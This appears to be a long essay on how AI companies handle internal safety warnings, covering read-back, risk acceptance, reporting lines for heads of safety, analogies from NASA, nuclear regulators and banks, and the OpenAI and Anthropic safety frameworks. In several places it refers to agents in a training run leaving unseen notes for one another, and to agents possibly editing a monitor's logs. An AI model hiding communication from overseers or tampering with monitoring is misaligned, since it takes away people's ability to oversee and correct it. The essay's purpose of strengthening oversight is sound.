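The evidence is about as thin as Roger Boisjoly's before the Challenger launch, but an honest range helps. The range here is the usual 95% confidence interval for three cases in a sample of 200, and even at its low end, agents are leaving notes every day. The requested action also fits the uncertainty, since it doesn't require the company to abandon the run over three transcripts.

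An email should probably start with the danger and the action, whatever order the form uses. Hospital staff use a format called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) for urgent calls. One participant in *Qualitative Study on Safe and Effective Handover Information* thought it suited a call to the emergency team better than a fuller handover format, because the caller has to be "really direct" about the reason for calling.

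The default action is the part most likely to be missing. If a researcher writes one into a requirement, it has force only if the chief executive has already agreed which kinds of requirement have a default and who carries it out. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a standing agreement like this, but it applies to alerts about models, not to memos from staff. Chief executives will agree more readily to defaults that cause little disruption and can be reversed, such as a pause, than to ones that destroy work.

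### Five stages of an answer

A reply of "Got it, we're on this" could mean almost anything. It helps to separate five stages: received, understood, decided, resourced and verified.

Once a requirement reaches the chief executive, they have understood it when they can explain the danger and the request in their own words. They decide by accepting it, refusing it or asking for specific evidence by a specific date. An acknowledgement covers receipt, understanding and decision. The requirement is resourced when the chips and engineers have arrived, and verified when someone independent has run the closing test and the work has passed.

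People easily mistake one stage for another. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* gives the example of WhatsApp, which shows when a message has been sent, received and seen, but the sender needs a reply to know whether the other person understood it. Even a reply may not show understanding. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, a study of real and simulated trauma teams, found that confirmations were among the most common things team members said, but that most were just "yes" or "OK".

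A request for more evidence can also become a way to avoid deciding. NASA's managers did this when they let the deadline for the foam report slip until after Columbia's flight. Such a request needs its own deadline and a default decision that applies if the deadline is missed, or the original requirement goes unanswered.

A decision can also stall before it gets the resources it needs, as apparently happened with OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team. Somebody therefore has to keep each requirement open until it passes its closing test, and that person should not be someone whose project the requirement delays.

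### Repeating the message back

The best-known way to check understanding is closed-loop communication, which began in the military and aviation and spread to medicine. *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication* defines it as an exchange in which the sender asks a named person for something, that person acknowledges the request aloud, ideally by repeating it, and the sender confirms. For example, a doctor asks a particular nurse for one milligram of adrenaline, the nurse repeats the drug and the dose, and the doctor confirms them.

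The same exchange works in writing. If the chief executive replies, "You want better monitoring on the new run by Friday," the head of safety can answer that engineers also need to cut off the software store today. Without the repetition, they might not discover the mistake until Friday.

Even people who know the method don't always use it. In *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, trauma teams closed the loop for 111 of 151 medication orders (73.5%) and 13 of 21 blood orders (61.9%). The study was prompted by an accident in which a young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive after an incomplete spoken order.

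There is some evidence that closing the loop helps. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* cites research linking it to faster work during resuscitation. It is also part of I-PASS, a structured handover for doctors changing shifts. The outgoing doctor explains how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs to be done and describes what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then summarises it all back. According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30% when Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS at nine training programmes for doctors in the United States and Canada.

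It isn't clear how much of this came from the summary at the end. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* describes I-PASS as a bundle of measures, and the hospitals introduced them together. Better handovers also don't always measurably improve patients' health. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) analysed 705 handovers and found improvement in eight of nine elements after 18 months, but no significant change in readmissions.

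The habit also fades. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* identifies keeping up compliance as the most evident weakness of I-PASS. It cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. An AI company could similarly design its requirement form so that nobody can record a decision until the recipient has restated the danger and the sender has confirmed the restatement.

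None of these studies involved executives. A nurse repeats a dose, while a chief executive has to restate an argument, which is harder and leaves more room for a fluent but empty paraphrase. But the exchange takes only a few minutes, so a benefit much smaller than 23% would still justify it.

### Refusal, silence and risk acceptance

A chief executive who refuses a requirement and gives reasons has answered it. Safety staff are sometimes wrong, and sometimes the danger they identify is real but not serious enough to justify what it would take to remove it. The reasons also let safety staff correct a factual mistake, prepare for the danger or take the matter to the board.

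A leader can benefit from leaving a safety requirement unanswered. The project loses no time, and if something goes wrong, nobody can show that the leader chose to take the risk. A default action removes this advantage because the training run can't go ahead until the leader answers.

If the chief executive wants to go ahead despite the danger, the answer should be a written risk acceptance. It needs the chief executive's name, the reasons, an end date and the conditions that would reopen the decision. For the unmonitored run, the chief executive might accept the risk of unseen notes between agents until 14 March, because monitoring would delay the run by nine days and engineers have already cut off the software store. The acceptance might lapse early if a new sample finds notes in more than 5% of transcripts or if any agent reaches the internet.

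Some organisations already require part of this. Officials who evaluate drugs at the Food and Drug Administration must write a memo explaining any decision that goes against a recommendation, according to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Requiring formal risk acceptance does not by itself stop people from accepting the same risk repeatedly. Lawrence Mulloy's repeated waivers for the space shuttle's seals were a kind of formal risk acceptance, but his superiors did not know about them. To prevent this, each acceptance should go automatically to the next level of management, and someone more senior than the original signer should have to sign any renewal.

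A signed acceptance would probably look no worse in court than a dated requirement that nobody answered. A company's lawyers may still object that it would help anyone who sues, and California's complaint against OpenAI does allege that the company acted "knowingly".

### The accountable executive

Part 5 of the US federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Safety Management Systems*, 2015) requires each company it covers to name an accountable executive. This person has final authority over the company's operations, controls the money and staff those operations need, and remains ultimately responsible for their safety. The executive must sign the safety policy, regularly review the company's safety performance, and act when it falls short. Airlines are already covered, while smaller commercial operators and many aircraft manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply.

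The accountable executive should both be responsible for safety and control the resources it requires. A head of safety who can't hire anyone or reallocate computing chips would not qualify, however senior their title. At an AI company, the accountable executive would almost certainly be the chief executive.

The rules let the accountable executive delegate work but not ultimate responsibility. The company must state which levels of management may accept a risk. Before putting a safeguard in place, it must also judge whether the safeguard would make the risk acceptable, which is close to writing the test for closing a requirement in advance. The rules also require a confidential system for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal. They don't set a deadline for answering individual reports, so an AI company that copied them would need to add one.

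### NASA's formal dissent

NASA staff can challenge a decision after it has been made. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that an individual judges is not in NASA's best interests and is important enough for higher management to review promptly.

At NASA, a dissenter first goes to a technical authority, a senior specialist in engineering, safety or health whose authority runs parallel to that of the project's managers. Both sides then agree on what they disagree about, a form of read-back, and each sets out the risks as it sees them. They identify the points in dispute, and a manager decides. A dissenter who is still unconvinced can appeal to higher levels, up to the head of the agency, and NASA forbids retribution.

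The threshold for using this route is deliberately high. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of training slides, lists "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" among the attitudes that do not meet it.

Managers benefit from the procedure too. Hyde and colleagues describe a problem they call "churn", which most often occurs when a project has accepted a technical risk but the argument continues because nobody has filed a dissent to force a resolution. The procedure's weakness is that NASA expects the dissenter to bring data and a well-supported argument, which Boisjoly would have struggled to do. A default action is better for cases like his, because work stops while somebody gathers the data.

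### How nuclear regulators rate their own system

The NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, gives its employees two formal ways to disagree. They can use the non-concurrence process to object to a draft before the agency adopts it, or file a differing professional opinion to challenge a position the agency has already taken. The agency has surveyed its staff about both for years, so it is one of the few organisations where outsiders can see what employees think of such a system.

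Few people use the second route. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004. Only 15% of staff said they would be unwilling to file one, but 18% thought it could harm their careers and another 46% weren't sure. An earlier inspector general's audit, *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, had also found a strong perception that filing damaged careers.

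The people who had filed were happier than this suggests. Nine of the 12 filers still at the agency answered a survey. All nine said management had heard their views, eight felt fairly treated, and seven said their views had received full consideration. The survey excluded filers who had left the agency, including any who left in disgust.

Employees who had used the non-concurrence process were much less positive. *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (Government Executive, 2014) reports that 63% of those surveyed felt excluded from work activities afterwards, and only 32% said managers had fully considered their views before deciding. Lochbaum found that every respondent to a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions reported negative consequences (*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, 2018).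 Lochbaum, a critic of the agency, acknowledged that this result might come from a single respondent.

The larger surveys are more reliable. In February 2020, 2,132 employees, 76% of those invited, took part in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020). Fewer than half of the responses about the processes for differing views were favourable, which was true of only four of the survey's 13 categories. Non-supervisory staff rated these processes significantly lower than the agency as a whole did. Opinions of the processes were among the three strongest predictors of how people rated the agency's safety culture, though people who distrust management may simply give both low ratings.

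Speed is another problem. Non-concurrences have historically taken 59 business days, or nearly 12 weeks, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports that differing professional opinions sometimes take years. Heron, the invented model in the earlier example, went from its first worrying test to its launch in fewer than 59 business days.

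Harrison's review collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes. People who filed objections mostly worried about whether the process worked, while those who ruled on them mostly worried about the time it took. Harrison called this split the biggest challenge of the project, and an AI company that invites more warnings will face it too.

Still, the NRC's records let outsiders check its answers. In a letter the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, two senior members of Congress asked for every formal dissent on the agency's current rules overhaul, with management's response to each. An AI company that answers warnings in conversation would have few records to provide.

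### Two grave warnings in 200

Suppose a company's staff raise 200 warnings in a year, two of them grave. The safety function screens them and passes on 90% of the grave warnings and 5% of the rest to the chief executive. On average, the chief executive receives about 12 warnings, of which about two are grave (0.9 × 2 = 1.8) and about ten are not (0.05 × 198 = 9.9).

A chief executive who sees that ten of those 12 came to nothing may tell the safety staff to be more selective. The table shows what happens if they comply and what happens if they become less selective instead.

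| Filter | Grave warnings caught | Others let through | Number sent up | Share that are grave | Chance of missing at least one grave warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 1% | about 3 | 41% | 51% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | about 12 | 15% | 19% |
| Loose | 98% | 20% | about 42 | 5% | 4% |

The strict filter makes the safety staff look much more accurate, but it is more likely than not to miss one of the two warnings that matter. When grave dangers are rare, most warnings that pass even a good filter are false alarms, so a chief executive should not judge the staff by how often they are right.

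The figures also help decide what a warning should trigger. With the medium filter, a warning that gets through has a 15% chance of being grave. A precaution that would prevent the harm is therefore worth taking if the harm would be more than about 6.5 times as bad as taking the precaution. A day's pause easily meets that threshold when the danger is a break-in at another company, but cancelling a model might not.

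A second check works better than a stricter filter. Suppose the company pauses the work behind each of the 12 warnings for a few days and runs another test, which detects 95% of the grave ones and wrongly confirms 20% of the rest. Fewer than four warnings then need a major decision, and nearly half of those are grave. The chance of missing at least one grave warning is 27%, compared with 51% for the strict filter, which sends up about the same number of warnings. A short pause should therefore require little evidence, and a major decision should require more and wait for the second test.

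The roughly 188 warnings that go no further still need an answer, but it can be short. Lutz and Cole recommend an NRC procedure as a model. It lets inspectors drop a question of very low safety significance if they write down why, and reopen it if new information appears. A written log also lets someone notice when two minor reports describe the same thing, as the reports of the agents' message board at OpenAI did in May and June.

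### Can a leader approve a requirement without grasping it?

A chief executive could sign every form correctly and still not understand the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, gave reasons to worry about this in two 2017 fictional dialogues on "security mindset". He contrasts a security mindset with ordinary paranoia, which means blocking the attacks one has thought of. Ordinary paranoia leads someone to encrypt the file of users' passwords, while a person with a security mindset asks why the system needs to store the passwords at all, and keeps only scrambled versions that never need unscrambling. The system's safety then depends on one fewer assumption. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about projects that try to add this way of thinking late, as another item on a list.

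For the unmonitored training run, the worry would be that the chief executive approves the monitor and thinks of it as a piece of software the company now has. A month later, they might approve another run in which the agents can edit the monitor's logs. The company would still meet the requirement as written, but the monitor would no longer serve its purpose.

Read-back only partly shows that a leader has understood a requirement. In the NRC's non-concurrence process, according to Lutz and Cole, leaders must summarise the objection in their own words, and the dissenter reviews the summary and signs off on it. A leader could pass this check without understanding the objection, by relying on memory or an assistant's help. A better test is to ask about a case that the requirement doesn't mention, such as whether the danger would remain if the agents lost the software store but could still write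 to a shared calendar. A leader who understands that the problem is unseen communication will say yes, while one who thinks the problem is the software store itself will probably say no.

The requirement still does some good if the chief executive fails that test, because the monitor has to catch 18 of 20 planted examples and someone outside the training team has to check that it does. Similarly, an airline's chief executive makes passengers safer by funding inspections, even if he or she can't explain metal fatigue.

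Yudkowsky's point still mostly holds for decisions that no requirement covers, such as which products to promise customers or what the next model should be able to do. Safety staff can't write a requirement about a plan they haven't seen, so if the chief executive doesn't have a security mindset, someone who does needs to be involved while the plan is still easy to change.

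## To whom should the head of safety report?

A well-written requirement names the person who must decide, but the head of safety usually has to take it to their own manager first. That manager also sets the head of safety's priorities and pay. If the manager is responsible for releasing the next model too, they have a strong reason to weaken the requirement.

### Four possible lines

The head of safety at an AI company could report to the chief executive, to the head of research or product, to the board, or to both the chief executive and the board.

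| Head of safety reports to | Access | Independence | Technical knowledge | Influence over daily work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Direct, if the chief executive makes time | Free of the research and product heads, but not of the person who sets the launch date | Good only if research teams keep sharing their plans | Strong when the chief executive gives visible support |
| Head of research or product | At least one step from the chief executive | Weak, because the boss runs the work under review | Best under research, weaker under product | Strongest, because safety staff join the planning early |
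| Board | Direct to the directors, perhaps poor to the chief executive | Strongest | Likely to fade with distance from the work | Weakest |
| Chief executive and board | Direct to both | Strong, if the directors control pay and dismissal | As under the chief executive | Nearly as strong as under the chief executive |

A head of safety who reports to the chief executive can sometimes settle a dispute in one conversation, because the chief executive can move chips and engineers between departments. The main weakness of this arrangement is the chief executive's limited time. A head of safety who gets ten minutes a month has less access than you would expect from the organisation chart.

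A head of research can tell the safety staff much earlier what the company plans to train, and can often provide the chips they need without asking anyone. But that person would also have the final say in disagreements between safety and research. When the chief executive in the Heron example refused a three-week delay, the refusal and the reasons went to the board. If a head of research refused the same delay, it would look like an argument inside one department, and the chief executive might never hear of it. A head of product is probably a worse choice, with less technical knowledge to offer and a stronger interest in meeting launch dates.

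If the head of safety reports only to the board, the chief executive will find it hard to silence the head of safety. But directors meet a few times a year and can't decide at short notice whether to stop a training run. Researchers may also come to see the safety staff as inspectors and stop mentioning half-understood problems, which are the ones most worth hearing about early. Reporting only to the board suits internal audit better, because auditors only check controls that other people build.

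When the head of safety reports to both the chief executive and the board, it is less clear whose priorities come first. The chief executive may want the safety staff to work on next month's launch while the directors want a review of the last one. The directors also need real influence over the head of safety's pay and dismissal, or the head of safety will in practice answer only to the chief executive.

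### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In March 2026 Altman gave up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams. The Information reported that he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". Safety moved under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security under Brockman, the president.

This may explain why, by employees' accounts, Brockman was more involved in day-to-day security decisions than Altman. If the two employees who warned about weak monitoring sent their emails after March, Brockman and Chen were the natural people to reply, and Altman might have learned of the warning only if one of them told him.

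The next change came in July, when Chen told staff in a memo obtained by Zeff, a reporter at Wired, that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain took over his post on an interim basis, under Glaese, who reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* in the newsletter aidatumpoint.

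Wired reported the reorganisation on 10 July, three days after OpenAI restarted its hacking tests and one day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The reorganisation can't explain why nobody escalated the agents' message board in May. But the safety staff were changing managers in the same week that somebody needed to connect the May and June reports. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites Wired's later description of a "messy reorganization" of the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models.

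At the end of July, OpenAI made a change to its Preparedness team that the Financial Times described as disbanding it, which OpenAI denied. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its first version of the story to say that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Scandinaro had joined from Anthropic in February, so he led the team for about five months. According to The Next Web, he now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

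The reporting line is fairly clear, and it matters more than the disagreement over the word "disbanded". As of OpenAI's statement of 18 August, the leads for its three areas of catastrophic risk reported to Jain, who reported to Glaese. Glaese reported to Chen, who presumably reported to Altman. OpenAI called Jain "our head of safety" in the statement, without the word "interim", but doesn't seem to have announced a permanent appointment.

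The earlier model's invented figure of 0.8 per step gives a rough idea of how these changes affect a warning, assuming that Heidecke reported directly to Altman before March, as Altman's "direct oversight" implies.

| Period | People who must pass the warning on | Chance that it reaches Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | Head of safety | 80% |
| March to July | Head of safety, Chen | 64% |
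| From July | Head of safety, Glaese, Chen | 51% |

A warning that starts with one of the three risk leads has one more step to travel, which lowers the last figure to 41%.

Jain can also email Altman, and OpenAI's staff have sometimes worked far outside their reporting lines. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they describe how Balesni talked with "board members and the C-suite" about an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, while also checking in with his own managers. They believed this was within the company's norms. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for dismissing him, informal access like his lasts only as long as senior people welcome it, while a formal reporting line depends less on their goodwill.

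### Should safety staff work inside the teams that build the models?

OpenAI's leaders argue that the changes bring safety closer to decisions. Chen wrote in a memo that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026), he said he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Brockman gave a similar reason for the Preparedness change. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, he said that more advanced technology needed "more robust" safeguards and closer integration between safety, security and model development.

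This argument is serious because safety staff who see a model shortly before launch can do little except ask for a delay. If they had attended the planning meeting, they might have got a monitor built into the training run with almost no delay. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, and that its assessors may be far from the engineers who know the models best. Many security organisations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for these reasons.

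Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Chen's explanation strengthens their case. If models now arrive faster, the safety staff will need to ask for extra time more often, and they now have to ask the executive responsible for the pace. Security has a similar problem. Zeff reports that Brockman, who already ran OpenAI's product teams, also took charge of its go-to-market strategy in July. If he still oversaw security then, a security requirement that would delay a product went to the person in charge of selling it.

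Subject specialists can also miss a danger that spans several subjects. For example, a group of agents leaving notes for one another during a hacking test is partly a cybersecurity matter and partly a question of whether people still control the models. The Next Web complained that, after the Preparedness change, no single team looks at the risks as a whole. The three leads all report to Jain, so she can still combine what they find, but she also has to run the rest of the safety work.

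The turnover may do as much damage as the structure. Before Scandinaro, the Preparedness post passed from Aleksander Madry to two senior executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng. Weng left the company and Quiñonero Candela moved to lead recruiting in 2025, after which nobody held the job permanently for months, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI also broke up its mission alignment team early in 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Five months is little time for a head of safety to learn which managers soften bad news and to earn the trust of those who don't.

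None of this proves that OpenAI reorganised to weaken its safety staff. Gizmodo, which mocked the turnover among the company's safety leaders, acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of a plan to cut safety procedures and ship faster. Its more generous explanation was that the points at which a company needs safety checks keep moving because the industry is young. OpenAI also partly paused work on Astra about a week after the Preparedness change. That counts against the prediction that nobody would be left to stop a model, although a written threshold and a recent disaster also put pressure on the company to pause.

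A company can decide where safety staff work separately from who controls their careers, though both sides tend to treat these as one question. OpenAI could seat its cybersecurity lead with the engineers who train coding agents and invite the lead to every planning meeting, while Jain, who would report to Altman and the directors, decided the lead's pay and promotion. Chen would still get early advice, but he would not control the careers of the people giving it. NASA does something similar with its technical authorities. The arrangement would be somewhat less convenient for Chen, since he could no longer reassign the safety staff himself when a project fell behind.

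### What is known about the other companies

OpenAI's reporting lines are unusually well known because many people have left and many memos have leaked. The evidence about its competitors is older and mostly indirect.

TechCrunch reported in May 2024 that Jan Leike, who had just left OpenAI to lead a new safety team at Anthropic, would report to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. Anthropic made Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer later that year. In an August 2024 Alignment Forum post about their work, members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team named Shane Legg, a company co-founder, as their executive sponsor. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) described a Responsible AI Council led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

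| Company | Best evidence of the line | Source and date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Risk leads to Jain, Glaese, Chen and presumably Altman | Zeff, July 2026; aidatumpoint, July 2026; OpenAI's statement to Engadget, August 2026 | Any change since August; whether Jain has a direct line to the directors |
| Anthropic | Leike to Kaplan | TechCrunch, May 2024 | Current line unconfirmed |
| Google DeepMind | Legg as executive sponsor | Team's own post, August 2024 | A sponsor may not be a manager; current line unconfirmed |
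| Microsoft | Council led by Smith and Scott | Microsoft, 2024 | A council is not a reporting line; current line unconfirmed |
| Meta | None confirmed | None | Who leads safety and to whom they report |
| xAI | None confirmed | None | Who leads safety and to whom they report |

Only the first row of the table describes 2026. Anthropic's arrangement in 2024 resembled OpenAI's present one more than one might expect from the companies' reputations, because its best-known alignment researcher also reported to a research executive. Unlike at OpenAI, that executive soon became formally responsible for the safety policy. Combining the two roles gives safety a senior advocate, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because one person has to weigh the research schedule against the policy.

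AI companies could publish their organization charts with very little effort. Anyone assessing a company would learn a good deal from one sentence naming its head of safety, that person's manager, and the directors the head of safety may approach without permission.

### The rule for large American banks

Banks had a similar problem before the financial crisis of 2007–08, when risk staff at some banks saw trouble but could not restrain the people making money. A later Federal Reserve rule, 12 CFR 252.33, requires bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $100 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

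Other parts of the rule make the double reporting line harder to evade. The risk committee must meet at least once a quarter and receive regular reports from the chief risk officer. An outside director must chair it, and at least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex firm. The officer must tell the committee about emerging risks and weaknesses in the bank's controls. The company must keep the officer's pay consistent with an objective assessment of risk.

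OpenAI already has most of what it would need to adopt a bank-style rule. The computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs its Safety and Security Committee, and Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of their agreements on the company's new structure. Under such a rule, Jain would report directly to Altman and to Kolter's committee. With the same invented figures, a chain of three people has a 51% chance of getting a warning to Altman. If the head of safety also had a direct line to the committee that worked 80% of the time, and the two routes failed independently, the chance that someone with authority over the launch heard the warning would rise to about 90%.

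AI companies might find the requirement on pay harder to meet than the second reporting line. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. Shares give the holder a financial stake in the success of the next launch, and they matter more as a company approaches a stock market listing. A board could pay the head of safety more in cash, or delay the shares for several years so that they lose value if a hidden danger comes to light.

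The rule does not help if nobody holds the post. Silicon Valley Bank, whose parent company was large enough for the rule to apply, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022 and failed in March 2023. The vacancy may not have caused the failure, because the bank's managers could see the danger from rising interest rates without a chief risk officer. But such gaps can easily last, as one did in OpenAI's Preparedness post, so an AI company that copies the bank rule should also name a deputy who takes over both reporting lines as soon as the head of safety leaves.

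### Do banks with powerful risk officers do better?

The best-known evidence comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013), which uses an index to measure the strength and independence of risk management at large American bank holding companies. The index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

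Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also predicted lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board, rather than to the chief executive, had smaller falls in share price and higher returns on equity during the crisis. Shareholder returns are a poor measure of safety, however, because an AI company's share price could rise while its models became more dangerous to the public.

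These results don't prove that a better reporting line made the banks safer. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid reckless loans, in which case the bank did well because its board was cautious, not because of the officer's standing. *This Time Is the Same* (2012), by Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, gives this explanation some support. Banks that did badly in the crisis of 1998 tended to do badly again in 2007–08, which suggests that a bank's appetite for risk can last for years.

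Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by comparing each bank with itself at different times, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks but not of changes in a bank's attitude to risk. If a frightened board promotes its risk officer and cuts risky lending in the same year, the promotion will look effective in the data. Cause could also run the other way, since a bank planning to take more risk may hire a stronger risk officer first, which would make risk officers look less useful than they are.

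There is also evidence that a chief risk officer can make matters worse. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that large American banks expanded their holdings of new and risky derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. They suggest that many of the new officers saw their job as increasing returns for shareholders, and that having a risk officer may have made traders and managers feel less responsible for watching their own risks.

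The same thing could happen at an AI company. Engineers who know that a powerful head of safety reviews every model may stop looking for problems themselves, and they are usually the first people able to notice one. This is the best reason to keep some safety staff on the teams that build the models, even if the head of safety reports elsewhere. It is also a reason to keep the engineer who runs a training job responsible for reporting what the job does.

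## Who must be told, and who decides, under company safety frameworks and the law?

The Federal Reserve specifies whom the chief risk officers of large American banks must report to. AI companies have mostly written such rules for themselves, in their safety frameworks. Lawmakers have begun to require these frameworks but have said little about who should make which decisions. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive takes part in every final decision, but the companies differ in who else must agree and when the directors find out.

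### A hacking result at OpenAI

Tests led OpenAI to rate its model Astra as Critical, and the company's Preparedness Framework sets out how such a finding should be handled. The written process starts with automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as attacks by human experts. If the SAG decides that it has, staff write a Safeguards Report. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or a narrower release.

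The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all the final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and must provide the resources for safeguards. Nothing in the framework would stop Altman from designating Mark Chen, who runs research and would then rule on the safety of his own department's models. It isn't publicly known whether Altman has designated anyone.

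The SAG is not very independent of the people it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any decision the group has to make. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which, in the framework's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This is defensible, because a committee that could block a launch by never finishing its work would have a veto that nobody had given it. But it is the reverse of a default action, since the launch can go ahead if the SAG says nothing.

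The chief executive may overrule the SAG, but the framework doesn't require leadership to write down why it rejected the SAG's advice. OpenAI does promise to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. This is a useful check, because an employee could compare the recommendation with what the company then did. For major releases, OpenAI says it will publish its reasons for going ahead, but it could do so without mentioning that the SAG had advised waiting.

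No rule requires anyone to tell the directors about a Critical finding, or about an overruled recommendation, before the launch. The framework does give the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. In an emergency, the SAG can process a report on a fast track and its chair coordinates with leadership, but the fast-track rules don't mention the board.

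### The rewrite that should have come first

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version of the framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. But it was still applying the 2025 text when it confirmed on 1 September 2026 that Astra was Critical, two weeks after announcing a rewrite. No finished rewrite seems to have appeared by early December.

The delay mattered in practice because the 2025 version lists possible safeguards and security controls only for the High level, the one below Critical. It never describes the Critical standard that OpenAI has to specify before work on such a model can continue. OpenAI therefore had to work out what protections would be enough for Astra while deciding whether Astra had them. Its staff may have chosen well, but a standard written this way can't restrain the chief executive much, because the people who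 want to release the model help write it.

An earlier change may also have mattered in the summer of 2026. The 2025 version gave less priority to safety drills and more to continuous testing of the company's safeguards. Testing a filter shows whether it works, but won't reveal that an on-call engineer and an incident leader each know only half of what is going on, which is roughly what happened before the attack on Hugging Face.

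### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. The new framework also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over a model. It also sets a lower threshold for harm, counting a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework addresses thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

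The document adds less about decisions, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who approves a release. Its main addition is the written justification for accepting a risk, which the SAG's recommendation is supposed to inform. This is close to a proper risk acceptance, but the document doesn't specify who signs it.

The second framework also shows how quickly such documents can go out of date. It lists the people who may propose changes, including the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness. Within about two months, the people who held those two posts were no longer in them. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to the framework, and material ones go to the SSC.

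The more important difference may be legal. California can punish a company for breaking its own official framework, and OpenAI names the new document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under the state's law. Only the Preparedness Framework requires development to halt at the Critical level. The new document describes a top tier of hacking ability in much the same terms but doesn't require a halt there. It says that OpenAI won't release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. So an employee who cites the halt to the chief executive is probably citing a promise rather than a legal duty, though a court might still hold OpenAI to it, for instance if the company had made misleading statements about following it.

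### A threshold at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December. A finding Anthropic announced in November shows how the policy works.

The finding concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats its threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of models by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the speed of progress.

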